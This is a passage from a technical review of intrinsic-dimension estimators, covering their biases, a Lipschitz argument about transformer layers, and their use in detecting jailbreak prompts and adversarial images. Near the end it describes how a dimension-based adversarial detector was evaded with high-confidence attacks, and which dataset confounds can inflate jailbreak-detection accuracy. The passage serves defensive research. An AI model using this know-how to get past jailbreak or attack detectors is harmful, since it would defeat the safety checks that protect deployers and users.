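Suppose each of $D$ coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Capelli shows that when the noise is moderate and $D$ is large, it adds nearly the same amount, $2D\sigma^2$, to every squared distance. Two neighbours at distances 0.10 and 0.12 have a ratio of 1.2. With 100 coordinates and $\sigma = 0.01$, the noise adds 0.02 to each squared distance, so the distances become 0.173 and 0.185 and the ratio falls to 1.07. A median ratio of 1.2 would imply a dimension of about 4, while a median of 1.07 would imply about 10.

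In general, this kind of noise multiplies the measured dimension by about $1 + 2D\sigma^2/r^2$. The error grows with sample size as $N^{2/d}$, because the neighbours get closer while the noise stays the same size. For a five-dimensional cube in 100 coordinates, increasing the sample from 100 points to 100,000 raised Capelli's TwoNN estimate from 4.2 to 4.9 without noise, and from 5.3 to 19.3 with $\sigma = 0.01$.

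*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026), a study of a different subject, reports a larger overestimate in an appendix. Adly planned to measure the dimension of a network's activations and first tested the estimators on spheres of known dimension from 1 to 8, using 500 points in 32 coordinates with noise of 0.05. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of about 2 to 18, giving 18.7 for a one-dimensional circle. Because the error exceeded the limit set before the experiment, Adly drew no conclusions from the dimension estimates.

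Noise probably helps explain the result for the circle. If the circle had a radius of 1, its 500 points were about 0.013 apart, while noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates would have moved a typical point by 0.28, more than twenty times as far. Adly attributes the result partly to the large number of coordinates. Schulte and Rügamer's results suggest that extra coordinates are harmless when they are empty, so the likelier problem is that each one added noise.

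It isn't obvious what counts as noise in a language model. The same model gives the same activations for the same text, apart from rounding, so there is no measurement error in the usual sense. However, small variations along thousands of directions affect the distances between activations as noise would, and they may carry information. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) calls estimation from noisy data "to some extent an ill-defined problem", because a cloud of points with noise in every direction really has as many dimensions as coordinates.

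The estimated dimension depends on the scale at which the data are examined. *LIDL* (Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues, 2022) describes a particle moving along a path on a plane, with its positions recorded imprecisely and then rounded. At the scale of the rounding, the data are isolated grid points with dimension zero. At the scale of the measurement error, they fill a two-dimensional band, and at larger scales they form a one-dimensional path. The dimension a researcher reports for activations likewise depends on which variations they treat as too small to count.

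### Uneven density and dependent points

Uneven density can distort the estimates more than a shortage of points. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux repeated their tests with points concentrated in some regions and sparse in others. With 2,000 points, TwoNN gave 6.4 for both a 10-dimensional sphere and a 20-dimensional one, and the MLE gave 5.7 for both, so neither estimator distinguished the two spheres. For methods based on PCA, they explain that neighbourhoods in sparse regions include distant points, and the few directions towards those points dominate. Uneven sampling did much less harm on another pair of surfaces, where TwoNN gave 9.2 and 16.2 for true dimensions of 10 and 20.

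Activations probably have uneven density too, since a prompt may repeat some words dozens of times and use others once. They also aren't independent, because each depends on the tokens before it.

In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) give a simple example of how dependence between points can distort the estimate. They placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, which has dimension one, and the TwoNN estimate grew without limit as they added points. Each interior point has one neighbour on either side at the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is 1, which corresponds to infinite dimension in TwoNN. Real text is not this regular, and Capelli found that changing the time between successive molecular shapes made little difference. Neither result shows how large the effect is for tokens.

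### Curvature

The effect of curvature depends on the size of the neighbourhood. On a curled sheet of paper, a neighbourhood that is too large includes points from adjacent layers of the roll, so it begins to look three-dimensional. In Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's tests on such a roll, local PCA estimated 2.99 dimensions with 500 points and 2.03 with 2,000, because the extra points made each neighbourhood smaller.

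Even without layers, bending a line shortens the straight-line distances between its points. A ball around a point on a circle therefore takes in points faster as it grows than it would on a straight line. When the ball's radius equals the circle's, the measured dimension is 1.10 instead of 1.

It might seem to follow that estimates on spheres are too high, but most of the estimators Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared were too low on spheres, and increasingly so as the dimension rose. The geometry of a sphere explains why. For evenly spread points on a $d$-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the density of neighbours at straight-line distance $r$ is proportional to

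$$r^{d-1}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{4}\right)^{(d-2)/2}$$

A flat surface has only the factor $r^{d-1}$, and curvature adds a second factor. This second factor is greater than one for a circle ($d = 1$) and exactly one for the surface of a globe ($d = 2$). On higher-dimensional spheres it is less than one, so neighbours accumulate more slowly than on a flat surface and the estimate is too low.

This formula accounts for almost all of TwoNN's error on spheres. With 2,000 points on a 20-dimensional sphere, a point has on average one neighbour within a distance of about 0.83, where the slope of $\log P$ is 16.7. With 500 points, the distance is 0.91 and the slope is 15.9. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's average estimates were also 16.7 and 15.9. Changing the sphere's radius from 0.01 to 100 made no difference to their estimates, because the distances between points scale with the radius and curvature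 matters only relative to the size of the neighbourhoods.

Researchers can't easily check whether this ratio is small for activations, because curvature is hard to measure. Describing how a 10-dimensional surface bends in a 4,096-dimensional space takes up to 40,860 numbers at every point. Chen, Latifi Jebelli and Rockmore (2025) argue in *Curvature of High-Dimensional Data* that the bias of the usual curvature estimates grows so sharply with dimension that the estimates may almost never be near the true value. They propose a correction and test it on spheres of up to 12 dimensions, but their formulas require a surface with only one dimension fewer than the space around it, and activations are very far from that case.

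### Estimators that resist underestimation

Three of the eight estimators that Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared held up well on clean, evenly sampled spheres. One was local PCA. Another, CA-PCA, adjusts local PCA for curvature. The third, DanCo, uses the angles between neighbours as well as their distances, and looks for the dimension at which simulated data best match the real data. All three did badly once there was noise, as the estimates for a 20-dimensional sphere with 2,000 points show:

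| Estimator | Clean | With noise of 0.1 per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Local PCA | 19.7 | 26.2 |
| CA-PCA | 20.2 | 35.4 |
| DanCo | 20.0 | 36.5 |
| TwoNN | 16.7 | 22.7 |
| MLE | 15.1 | 19.0 |

The MLE is closest to the truth in the noisy column only because its upward and downward errors nearly cancel. TwoNN's errors also nearly cancel with 500 noisy points, where it estimated 20.8, and adding 1,500 points made that estimate less accurate.

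Some estimators also did poorly on real data. Researchers generally put the dimension of a standard set of handwritten 1s between 8 and 11. CA-PCA estimated 85, local PCA 15, TwoNN 13 and the MLE 9. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suggest that many small but nonzero variances add up in data with hundreds of coordinates. Activations have thousands, so the results on handwriting are probably a better guide than those on spheres. DanCo also takes a lot of computation, because its original form simulates a dataset for every possible dimension up to the number of coordinates.

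Erba, Gherardi and Rotondo (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension estimation for locally undersampled data*, estimate dimension without close neighbours by fitting the distribution of all the distances between points in the cloud. On simulated cubes with up to 1,000 dimensions, 100 points were enough for errors of about 1%. The method also assumes that the cloud extends about equally in every direction, and its basic version fails on strongly curved clouds. A version applied to one neighbourhood at a time does better, but it still overestimated the dimension in the tightly curled centre of a roll.

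### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to compare clouds only at equal sample sizes. Capelli's estimates for one molecule were 13.1 from 10,000 shapes and 15.1 from 100,000, and a reader who didn't know the sample sizes could have taken this for a real difference. Viswanathan and colleagues removed this problem by cutting every prompt to the same length. Estimates from equal samples are still biased, though, and the bias may still differ between clouds if their noise or density differs.

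A more informative approach is to estimate the dimension from random subsets of different sizes and plot the results against $N$. A curve that rises and gradually flattens is probably due to a shortage of points, while noise makes the curve rise ever faster. Capelli also extrapolated from the curve. For the molecule, three versions of the fit gave limits between 23.5 and 25.3, close to the true 24, although no measured value was above 15.6. For the noisy five-dimensional cube at $\sigma = 0.005$, a fit with both a geometric term and a noise term gave 5.1, while a fit without the noise term gave 40. At $\sigma = 0.01$, even the full fit described the data poorly, because there was no range of subset sizes at which the errors from too few points and from noise were both small.

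Extrapolation needs a wide range of $N$, which a single prompt can't provide. Between 128 and 1,024 tokens, the term in $N^{-2/d}$ shrinks by a factor of 1.5 in ten dimensions and only 1.1 in forty. Many curves would fit estimates over such a narrow range.

The neighbourhood size can be varied for any point cloud, but this doesn't remove the trade-off between noise and curvature. Benkő and colleagues point out that using fewer points has the same drawback as using larger neighbourhoods, because both increase the distances over which the surface can bend. In high dimensions, a plateau can also be misleading, because an estimate that drifts as slowly as the one for the molecule will look flat over any modest range.

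The last remedy is calibration. A researcher applies the estimator to simulated clouds of known dimension with the same number of points, and uses the results to convert the estimate from the real data. Benkő and colleagues did this with cubes and found that a simple formula described the error,

$$d \approx \hat d\,e^{\alpha_N \hat d}$$

where $\alpha_N$ depends on the sample size. Their corrected estimator had the lowest error rate of those they compared on 15 test surfaces, but it still got the dimension wrong in about 28% of cases. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) describes a more thorough version called MiND_KL, which matches the whole distribution of neighbour distances against simulated balls of each dimension.

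Calibration is reliable only if the simulated cloud resembles the real one. TwoNN gave an estimate of 13.3 for Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's noisy 10-dimensional ball with 2,000 points. It gave 9.0 and 16.2 for their clean balls of 10 and 20 dimensions, so interpolating between those would adjust 13.3 to about 16, even further from the true value of 10. Calibration clouds therefore need realistic noise as well. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) takes a step in this direction by testing estimators with noise proportional to the size of the neighbourhoods.

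### When a biased estimate still ranks two clouds correctly

An estimate of dimension may help predict safety failures as long as it ranks prompts or models correctly, even if its values are wrong. Mordacq and colleagues ranked 33 image models by a dimension estimate based on the shortest network of lines connecting all the points. The rank correlation with the models' accuracy was about −0.8. It would be the same if every estimate were too low by a third, because the order of the models would not change.

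A biased estimate still ranks clouds correctly by true dimension if they have the same number of points and similar shape, density and noise, and the estimator settings are the same. The estimate then rises with the true dimension, as it did for the clean balls. It rises more slowly in high dimensions, so random error can more easily reverse the order of two high-dimensional clouds.

Uneven sampling or unequal noise can hide or reverse the order of the shapes' dimensions. With uneven sampling, the TwoNN estimator could not distinguish a 10-dimensional sphere from a 20-dimensional one. In another test, it gave 3.0 for a noisy one-dimensional helix and 2.0 for a clean two-dimensional cylinder.

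Comparing the same prompts before and after safety fine-tuning keeps the number of points and the text fixed, so it is safer than comparing two sets of prompts or two unrelated models. Fine-tuning could still shift the estimate by changing the density of the activations, for instance by drawing those of refused requests into tight groups. Researchers can check for this by simulating two clouds of equal dimension, one with the clustering and variances measured before fine-tuning and one with those measured after, and running the same estimator on both. If the estimates for the simulated clouds differ by as much as the real ones, the shift is not evidence of a change in dimension.

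## Do the estimates follow true dimension inside a transformer?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the estimates are wrong about how dimension changes across layers, as well as about its value at each layer. In trained networks the estimates rise over the early layers, but their paper offers a proof that the true dimension can't. Sampling errors would matter less if they were similar at every layer, because the estimates could then all be too low and still show the right trend.

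### The proof

The proof depends on how far a layer can stretch the distances between points. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number $L$ such that, for any two points $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Doubling every coordinate is Lipschitz with $L = 2$, but squaring a number isn't, because the factor by which it stretches distances grows without limit as the numbers get larger. Most operations in a neural network are Lipschitz, including matrix multiplication, residual addition and normalisation. Applying two Lipschitz functions in sequence is also Lipschitz, with a factor no larger than the product of their factors, so a network built entirely from such operations is Lipschitz.

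A Lipschitz function can crumple a sheet of paper or flatten it to a line, but it can't turn the sheet into a solid block. To see why, let $P(x,r)$ be the probability that a random point lies within $r$ of $x$ before the layer, and let $Q(y,r)$ be the same probability around $y = f(x)$ after it. Every point within $\rho$ of $x$ ends up within $L\rho$ of $y$, so $Q(y, L\rho) \ge P(x,\rho)$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\log (L\rho)$, which is negative when $\rho$ is small, reverses the inequality:

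$$\frac{\log Q(y, L\rho)}{\log (L\rho)} \le \frac{\log P(x,\rho)}{\log \rho + \log L}$$

As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, $\log \rho$ goes to minus infinity while $\log L$ stays fixed, so the $\log L$ term becomes negligible. The left side then approaches the pointwise dimension after the layer, and the right side approaches the dimension before it. A Lipschitz layer therefore can't raise the pointwise dimension, though it can lower it.

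Schulte and Rügamer then used GRIDE to estimate the dimension of last-token activations for 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They used six neighbourhood sizes, from neighbours 1 and 2 up to neighbours 32 and 64. The estimates rose in all three models, mostly in the early layers. The known tendency to underestimate high dimensions can't explain the rise, because if an error preserves the order of the layers, the estimates will still be flat or falling when the true dimension is. They conclude that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension.

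Their second argument is that the pointwise dimension of a language model's activations is exactly zero at every layer. The vocabulary is finite and so is every prompt, so the possible prompts could in principle be listed. Suppose one of them has probability $c > 0$. Any ball around its activation, however small, contains at least that much probability, so $P(x,r)$ never falls below $c$, and $\log P(x,r)/\log r$ goes to zero as $r$ shrinks. Nothing lies halfway between two words, but pixels approximate light, which varies continuously, so Schulte and Rügamer don't extend the argument to images.

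### What makes the estimates rise

All these estimators use ratios of neighbour distances, so Schulte and Rügamer looked at the distances themselves. The distances grow from layer to layer, and in the early layers the distance to the nearest neighbour grows by about as much as the distance to the 64th nearest. Adding the same amount to two unequal distances brings their ratio closer to one, which raises the estimate.

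The five neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.25 and 1.3 gave an MLE of about 7.3. Adding 1 to each distance lowers the average logarithm of the ratios from 0.137 to 0.074 and raises the estimate to 13.5. Doubling the original distances also moves the neighbours farther away, but leaves the estimate at 7.3.

The lengths of the activations closely follow the neighbour distances through the layers. But growing all the activations by the same factor would leave the dimension estimates unchanged, so the expansion must be uneven to change them. The number of coordinates can't explain the change in the estimates, because it is 4,096 at every layer. Nor can the average cosine similarity between prompts, which stays near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.

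Schulte and Rügamer's preferred explanation is that the variance spreads over more directions. They measured this spread with the von Neumann entropy, which is the logarithm of the effective rank computed from the eigenvalues. In all three language models, the entropy rises steeply in the early layers and falls in later ones, much like the GRIDE estimates. The two also move together in several image networks. If this explanation is right, a reported peak in local dimension mostly reflects a peak in a spectral measure like this entropy.

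Theory partly explains the resemblance. For a Gaussian cloud, the squared distance between two points is a weighted sum of squared random numbers, with weights proportional to the variances along the axes. Hadfield replaces this sum with a simpler random variable, for which the number of neighbours within $r$ grows roughly as $r^\nu$. With variances as the weights, $\nu$ is the participation ratio, so TwoNN should roughly return it. However, the replacement matches the typical distance between two points, while TwoNN uses the shortest distances. The approximation should work best in sparse, high-dimensional clouds, where even the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as an average point. Hadfield's own measure uses standard deviations instead of variances. For 1,000 points in a plane, where the true dimension is 2, it gave 1.51 and TwoNN gave 1.94.

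The resemblance between the curves is weak evidence, because any two quantities that rise and then fall over about thirty layers will look alike, even if they have different causes. A better test would change one while holding the other fixed. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) comes close to this. It compares TwoNN with the number of principal directions needed to cover 99% of the variance. Shuffling the words of the sentences lowered the TwoNN estimate and raised the number of directions. In Pythia models of seven sizes, the number of directions grew in proportion to the number of entries in the activation vectors, while TwoNN stayed in the tens.

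So local estimates don't just reflect the number of principal directions. The entropy may still explain them, because a count at a 99% threshold includes many directions with tiny variances, to which the entropy gives little weight. Lee and colleagues also tried the participation ratio, but didn't interpret it because it came out below TwoNN, which they thought was mathematically impossible. But a long, thin cloud of points can have a participation ratio below its TwoNN estimate, so the comparison they set aside may be the more useful one here.

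### A last token's next state depends on the other tokens

The proof requires the cloud after a layer to be a function of the cloud before it. This isn't true of last-token clouds, because each layer also uses the earlier tokens through self-attention. Two prompts could have identical last-token activations at layer 5 and different ones at layer 6 because their earlier tokens differ.

Suppose each prompt has two tokens, the first with vector $(a, 0)$ and the last with vector $(0, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ vary independently. The last-token cloud is a line. If attention adds the first token's vector to the last token's, the last token becomes $(a, b)$ and its cloud fills a plane, so the dimension rises from one to two even though the layer is Lipschitz. The theorem does hold for the whole prompt, treated as a single point with four coordinates. The cloud of these points has dimension two both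 before and after the layer.

Discarding the other tokens can't add dimensions, so the theorem implies that the last-token cloud at any layer has at most the dimension of the whole input sequence. Within that limit, its dimension can rise and fall from layer to layer.

In a real model, some rise in estimated dimension is almost unavoidable. Before the first layer of Llama, the last token's vector depends only on which token it is, so every prompt that ends in "of" occupies the same point. Attention then separates these prompts by the text that precedes the last token, so an accurate measure of how many ways last tokens differ should increase. Schulte and Rügamer themselves suggest that the model pushes last tokens apart by adding the context of each prompt. That explanation fits a real increase at least as well as it fits an artefact.

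They mention that a token's state depends on earlier positions but still apply the theorem to last-token clouds. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025), which takes the estimates at face value, studies last tokens in 28 models and likewise assumes that each layer maps one low-dimensional surface onto the next. Its estimates rise and fall most clearly in the MLP outputs, before the model adds them to the residual stream. Those outputs aren't a function of the previous layer's MLP outputs either, because each MLP also receives other information through the residual stream.

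The objection doesn't apply to Schulte and Rügamer's measurements on convolutional image networks, an older design without attention. They treated each image's full set of activations as one point, so the theorem applies directly. TwoNN estimates still rose through the early layers of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet networks. The rise remained in ResNet-34 when they measured each category of photograph separately, so mixing categories of different dimension doesn't explain it. These results are much better evidence than the language-model curves that an estimate can rise when the true dimension cannot.

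Clouds built from the tokens of one prompt are an intermediate case. The theorem would apply if every token could attend to all the others, because the layer would then update them all with the same function. But language models let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) have to attach a position to each token to describe this kind of attention as a single function. Two occurrences of the same word can start at the same point and then separate, so the dimension of these clouds can also rise.

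Schulte and Rügamer propose testing new estimators by checking that their estimates don't increase across the layers of a Lipschitz network. A perfect estimator could fail this test on last-token clouds. A fairer version would join the activations of all the tokens in each prompt into one vector (81,920 entries for 20 tokens in Llama) and check whether the estimate still rises.

### Whether attention is Lipschitz

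Another objection is that the proof fails for attention, which isn't Lipschitz. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that standard self-attention has no fixed Lipschitz constant $L$ when inputs can be arbitrarily large. One token's output can become ever more sensitive to its own input as the other tokens spread further apart.

In practice the inputs are bounded. Transformers normalise vectors before attention, which keeps them within a ball whose radius depends only on the model's parameters. Castin and colleagues show that attention is Lipschitz on such a ball, with a constant $L$ that grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. The bound also holds when tokens can attend only to earlier ones. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that a model's set of possible inputs is finite and therefore bounded anyway.

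This objection fails, but the size of $L$ still matters. In the proof, $\log L$ disappears as the radius goes to zero, but real activations are far enough apart that a large $L$ isn't harmless. Castin and colleagues measured the local stretching in attention layers on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT, an early language model, the stretching grew roughly as the fourth root of the passage length, so a passage sixteen times as long would allow about twice the stretching. In a trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than the square root of the length, apparently because longer inputs had larger vectors even after normalisation.

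### Dimension at a finite scale

If a layer stretches the thickness of a sheet one metre square and a millimetre thick by a factor of a thousand, the sheet becomes a cube. The stretching is Lipschitz with $L = 1{,}000$, and the true dimension is three both before and after, because even a thin sheet has some thickness. With a few thousand sample points, though, an estimator would give about two before the layer and nearly three after it. Both estimates are reasonable at the scale of the gaps between points. So even for whole-prompt clouds, an estimate can rise through a Lipschitz layer without a fault in the estimator.

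The zero-dimension argument has a similar answer. A sheet of paper has finitely many atoms, so its pointwise dimension is zero, but an ant can still walk across it in two independent directions. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ sequences of 20 tokens, far more than the 10,000 in a typical sample. Lee and colleagues accept that no continuous surface underlies the activations. They treat the estimate as the dimension a surface would have if these points had come from one.

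That reply works, but it means abandoning the idea of a single true dimension. If the estimates don't plateau, or if the plateau changes between layers, the hypothetical question has several answers.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the estimates are useful, using sentences from an artificial grammar. Each sentence had 12 variable positions, with 50 possible words for each. In one dataset they chose all 12 words independently. In the others they tied neighbouring words together in groups of two, three or four, leaving six, four or three independent choices. The frequency of each word stayed the same. In every Pythia model they tested, and in Llama and Mistral, the TwoNN estimate for the last token rose with the number of independent choices.

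The estimates didn't match the number of choices, however. In the trained Pythia models, the estimates for the 12-choice and three-choice datasets differed by about 25, although the number of choices differed by only nine. This may be because a choice among 50 words for one position in a sentence can add several dimensions to the activations. "Octopus", "lion" and "bee", for example, differ in size, habitat and much else. The ranking is still good evidence that, at a fixed layer and with carefully matched texts, the estimates respond to how many things vary independently, but safety researchers rarely have such well-matched texts.

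### Prediction without a true dimension

An estimate can predict what a model does even if it doesn't measure a true dimension. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, Cheng and colleagues found that models whose peak in estimated dimension began earlier were better at predicting text, with a rank correlation of 0.65. But such correlations can be fragile. Joshi and colleagues found that Llama models with lower estimates in the final layer tended to answer multiple-choice questions more accurately, but the correlation disappeared when they considered all the models that beat a baseline accuracy.

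If a jailbreak lowers the GRIDE estimate at layer 12, the ratios between neighbour distances have grown, and a detector could use that change. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model is representing fewer aspects of the request, as the "too few dimensions" hypothesis requires. The variance might have become concentrated in fewer directions, or the points might have become more clustered. Researchers can check the first possibility with little compute by calculating the entropy on the same activations. If the entropy predicts failures just as well, there is little reason to prefer the local estimate, which is harder to compute reliably. If the local estimate still predicts failures among clouds with equal entropy, it measures something that the spread of variance misses.

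The theorem is also less of a problem for studies of fine-tuning than for studies of layers, because it limits how dimension can change from one layer to the next within a model. Comparing layer 12 before and after safety fine-tuning involves two different models, and no layer maps the first model's activations to the second's. The true dimension could therefore rise or fall between them, as long as it stays within the limit set by the prompts.

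## Do jailbreak prompts differ in local dimension from ordinary prompts?

A detector can work with an inaccurate estimate of dimension, as long as the estimate differs between attacks and ordinary text and the difference holds up on new examples. Several groups have reported such differences, first in image classifiers and later in language models, but they measured the dimension of different sets of points, and ordinary features of the text could explain some of their results.

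### Adversarial images

The idea comes from research on adversarial images, which are altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier choose the wrong label. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that such images should have an unusually high local dimension. On their account, ordinary photographs lie on thin curved sheets in the space of all possible pixel values. An attacker can change every pixel independently, so the altered image very probably lands slightly off its sheet. Its nearest neighbours then come from more than one sheet and spread over more directions than the neighbours of an unaltered photograph.

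To test this, Ma and colleagues compared each image with 100 ordinary ones, computing the MLE in every layer of the classifier from the 20 or 30 nearest. They gave the results to a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the image is an attack. They evaluated it by AUC, the chance that it gives a random attack a higher probability than a random ordinary image (0.5 is guessing). Against the strongest of five attacks, the AUC was between 0.976 and 0.992 on three collections of small images. The ordinary images included some with random noise as large as the attacker's changes, so the detector couldn't succeed just by picking out altered images.

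The detector proved fragile. Attackers can choose how strongly the classifier must favour the wrong label, and Ma and colleagues had left this setting at zero. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) raised it in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 89% of attacks at zero but only 40% at the highest setting, even after they retrained it on attacks at that setting. When they trained it on a mixture of settings, it caught fewer than 45% of attacks at every setting. The AUC at the highest setting was still 0.83, so a detector can have a respectable AUC and still miss most attacks.

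Ma and colleagues also tried an attack designed to keep the estimated dimension low, and it failed at least 95% of the time. But they seem to have tested only low-confidence attacks. Lu and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already evaded the same detector with high-confidence images.

### A detector for prompts

Viswanathan and colleagues applied a similar method to text. They ran each prompt through Llama 3 8B and used GRIDE to estimate the dimension of its token cloud at every layer. This gave them about 32 numbers per prompt, which they used as inputs to a logistic regression. They used three public datasets, here called Malicious, Jailbreak and Attack, with prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. From each dataset they took up to 3,000 attacks and 3,000 harmless texts. They trained the regression on 80% of these and tested it on the rest, using five different splits.

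They compared the profiles with two guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. They also trained the same kind of classifier on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. They computed each layer's entropy with a trained converter that turns a middle layer's activations into a next-token prediction. The table gives the share of prompts each method classified correctly, along with results for shorter prompts.

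| | Malicious | Jailbreak | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension profile | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Entropy profile | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Dimension profile, 100–200 tokens | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Entropy profile, 100–200 tokens | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The dimension profile does much better than the guard models, but the comparison favours it. Its classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples from the same dataset as the test, whereas the guard models were used as released, with their own definitions of unsafe text. A fairer comparison would be with a guard model trained further on the same examples, or with a simple classifier based on word counts.

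Accuracy on evenly balanced data also overstates how useful a detector would be in practice. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is an attack and the detector is right 94% of the time on both attacks and ordinary prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would catch 94 of the 100 attacks and raise about 6,000 false alarms.

On the Attack dataset, the classifier reached about 85% accuracy using only the layers up to the middle of the network, so a developer could in principle stop a suspicious prompt before the model finished processing it. Classifiers trained on the Malicious or Attack dataset also worked well on the other datasets, which suggests that they learned more than features specific to their training dataset.

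Viswanathan and colleagues don't report whether attacks have a higher or lower dimension than harmless texts. A logistic regression can separate them equally well in either case, and it can also use the shape of the profile, such as a peak that comes a few layers late. The accuracies therefore don't support either hypothesis, that safety fails when there are too few dimensions or that it fails when there are too many.

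### Dimension and surprisal

Viswanathan and colleagues found that local dimension rises with surprisal from the early layers onwards, which is one reason to expect jailbreak prompts to differ from ordinary ones. Attacks that contain odd wording or gibberish will have high surprisal and probably a high dimension too, but a fluent role-play might have neither.

They explain the relationship in three steps, starting from the last layer. First, the model multiplies the last layer's activations by a fixed matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. This barely changes the dimension, and the logarithms of the dimensions before and after have a correlation of 0.98. Second, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, whose entropy has a correlation of 0.6 with the logarithm of the logits' dimension. Third, entropy is the expected surprisal under these probabilities,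 so over a long prompt it nearly equals the actual surprisal.

The middle step needs the most explanation, and they support it with a simplified example. Suppose that only $d$ tokens can come next, and that every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The probabilities have to add up to one, so they can vary in $d-1$ independent directions. The average entropy is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{d} \approx \log d - 0.42$$

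With 10 possible tokens, the average uncertainty is 1.93, and with 20 it is 2.60. Each doubling adds about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Uncertainty therefore grows with the logarithm of the dimension, which is why surprisal was compared with that logarithm.

Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the relationship between local dimension and entropy is a general property of the softmax, but they don't prove this for realistic logits. The softmax alone can't guarantee it, because multiplying every logit by ten leaves the GRIDE estimate unchanged but lowers the entropy by putting far more of the probability on the top token. The relationship must therefore also depend on how trained models scale and arrange their logits. Even in the paper's own data, a correlation of 0.6 leaves nearly two-thirds of the variance in entropy unexplained.

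In GPT-2 and Pythia models, prompts with a higher dimension at a middle layer also tend to have a higher entropy there. In Llama, the correlation is negative in the middle layers, reaching about −0.5 around layer 20. Viswanathan and colleagues don't explain this difference, but it shows that the dimension profile isn't simply a copy of the entropy profile in Llama, the model they used for detection. A next step would be to give one classifier both profiles and the prompt's average surprisal, and test whether dimension improves accuracy.

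### What else could separate the two groups

The result on the Attack dataset has the clearest alternative explanation. The dataset's source contained only jailbreaks, so Viswanathan and colleagues took the harmless texts from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers, code and other documents. Jailbreaks are instructions addressed to an assistant, but most texts in the Pile are not. A classifier could reach 90% by distinguishing instructions from documents, without detecting anything about attacks. This is plausible because Domenichelli and colleagues found that simple features of style account for about half the variation in local dimension.

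Labels are another problem. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that public datasets of this kind sometimes mix toxic or political text with real attacks, and often consist mostly of engineered prompts. A detector might therefore recognise popular jailbreak templates but miss an attack written in ordinary language.

Length could matter because the estimates depend on the number of tokens. In ten dimensions, going from 500 tokens to 1,000 reduces the leading error by about 13%, so if attacks tended to be longer than harmless texts, their estimates would be slightly higher from length alone. Length can't be the main explanation on two of the datasets. When Viswanathan and colleagues trained classifiers on prompts within narrow length ranges, such as 300 to 400 tokens, accuracy was still between 0.88 and 0.97 on the Attack dataset and between 0.79 and 0.97 on Malicious.

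The results on the Jailbreak dataset are more puzzling. Accuracy was 0.92 for prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, but only 0.68 for those of 400 to 500. Random error in the estimates doesn't grow suddenly enough as prompts get shorter to explain this drop. The entropy classifier's accuracy instead rose from 0.65 on the long prompts to 0.98 on the shorter ones. Perhaps the long prompts in this dataset come from different sources than the short ones, in which case the 0.92 may reflect those sources more than jailbreaks.

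This is also the only dataset on which dimension beat entropy in the main comparison. On Malicious and Attack, dimension did better only for prompts of 500 to 600 tokens, where its accuracy was 0.97 on both datasets, compared with the entropy profile's 0.92 on Malicious and 0.88 on Attack. Below 500 tokens, entropy did better on all three datasets. Entropy works on short prompts because it doesn't require a cloud of neighbours, and most harmful requests are short.

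The most worrying evidence comes from *What Intermediate Layers Know*, in which Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) computed the entropy at each token in a middle layer and counted how often it fell from one token to the next. (For Gemma they counted rises, because the pattern was reversed.) This count separated harmful requests from everyday ones with an average AUC of 0.94 in Llama, 0.94 in Qwen and 0.76 in Gemma. When they replaced the everyday requests with harmless ones that resemble harmful requests, such as a story that involves controlled substances, the AUC dropped to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.44. Values below 0.5 mean the harmless lookalikes usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful requests.

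Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the entropy pattern reflects how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful. They leave comparisons with simple measures of length and topic to future work, so length or topic could still explain the original separation. Local dimension might distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts that resemble them, even though entropy didn't, because the two measures behave very differently in Llama's middle layers. But Viswanathan and colleagues didn't choose their harmless texts to resemble attacks, so 94% is probably an upper estimate of how well their detector recognises harmful intent.

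### CurvaLID

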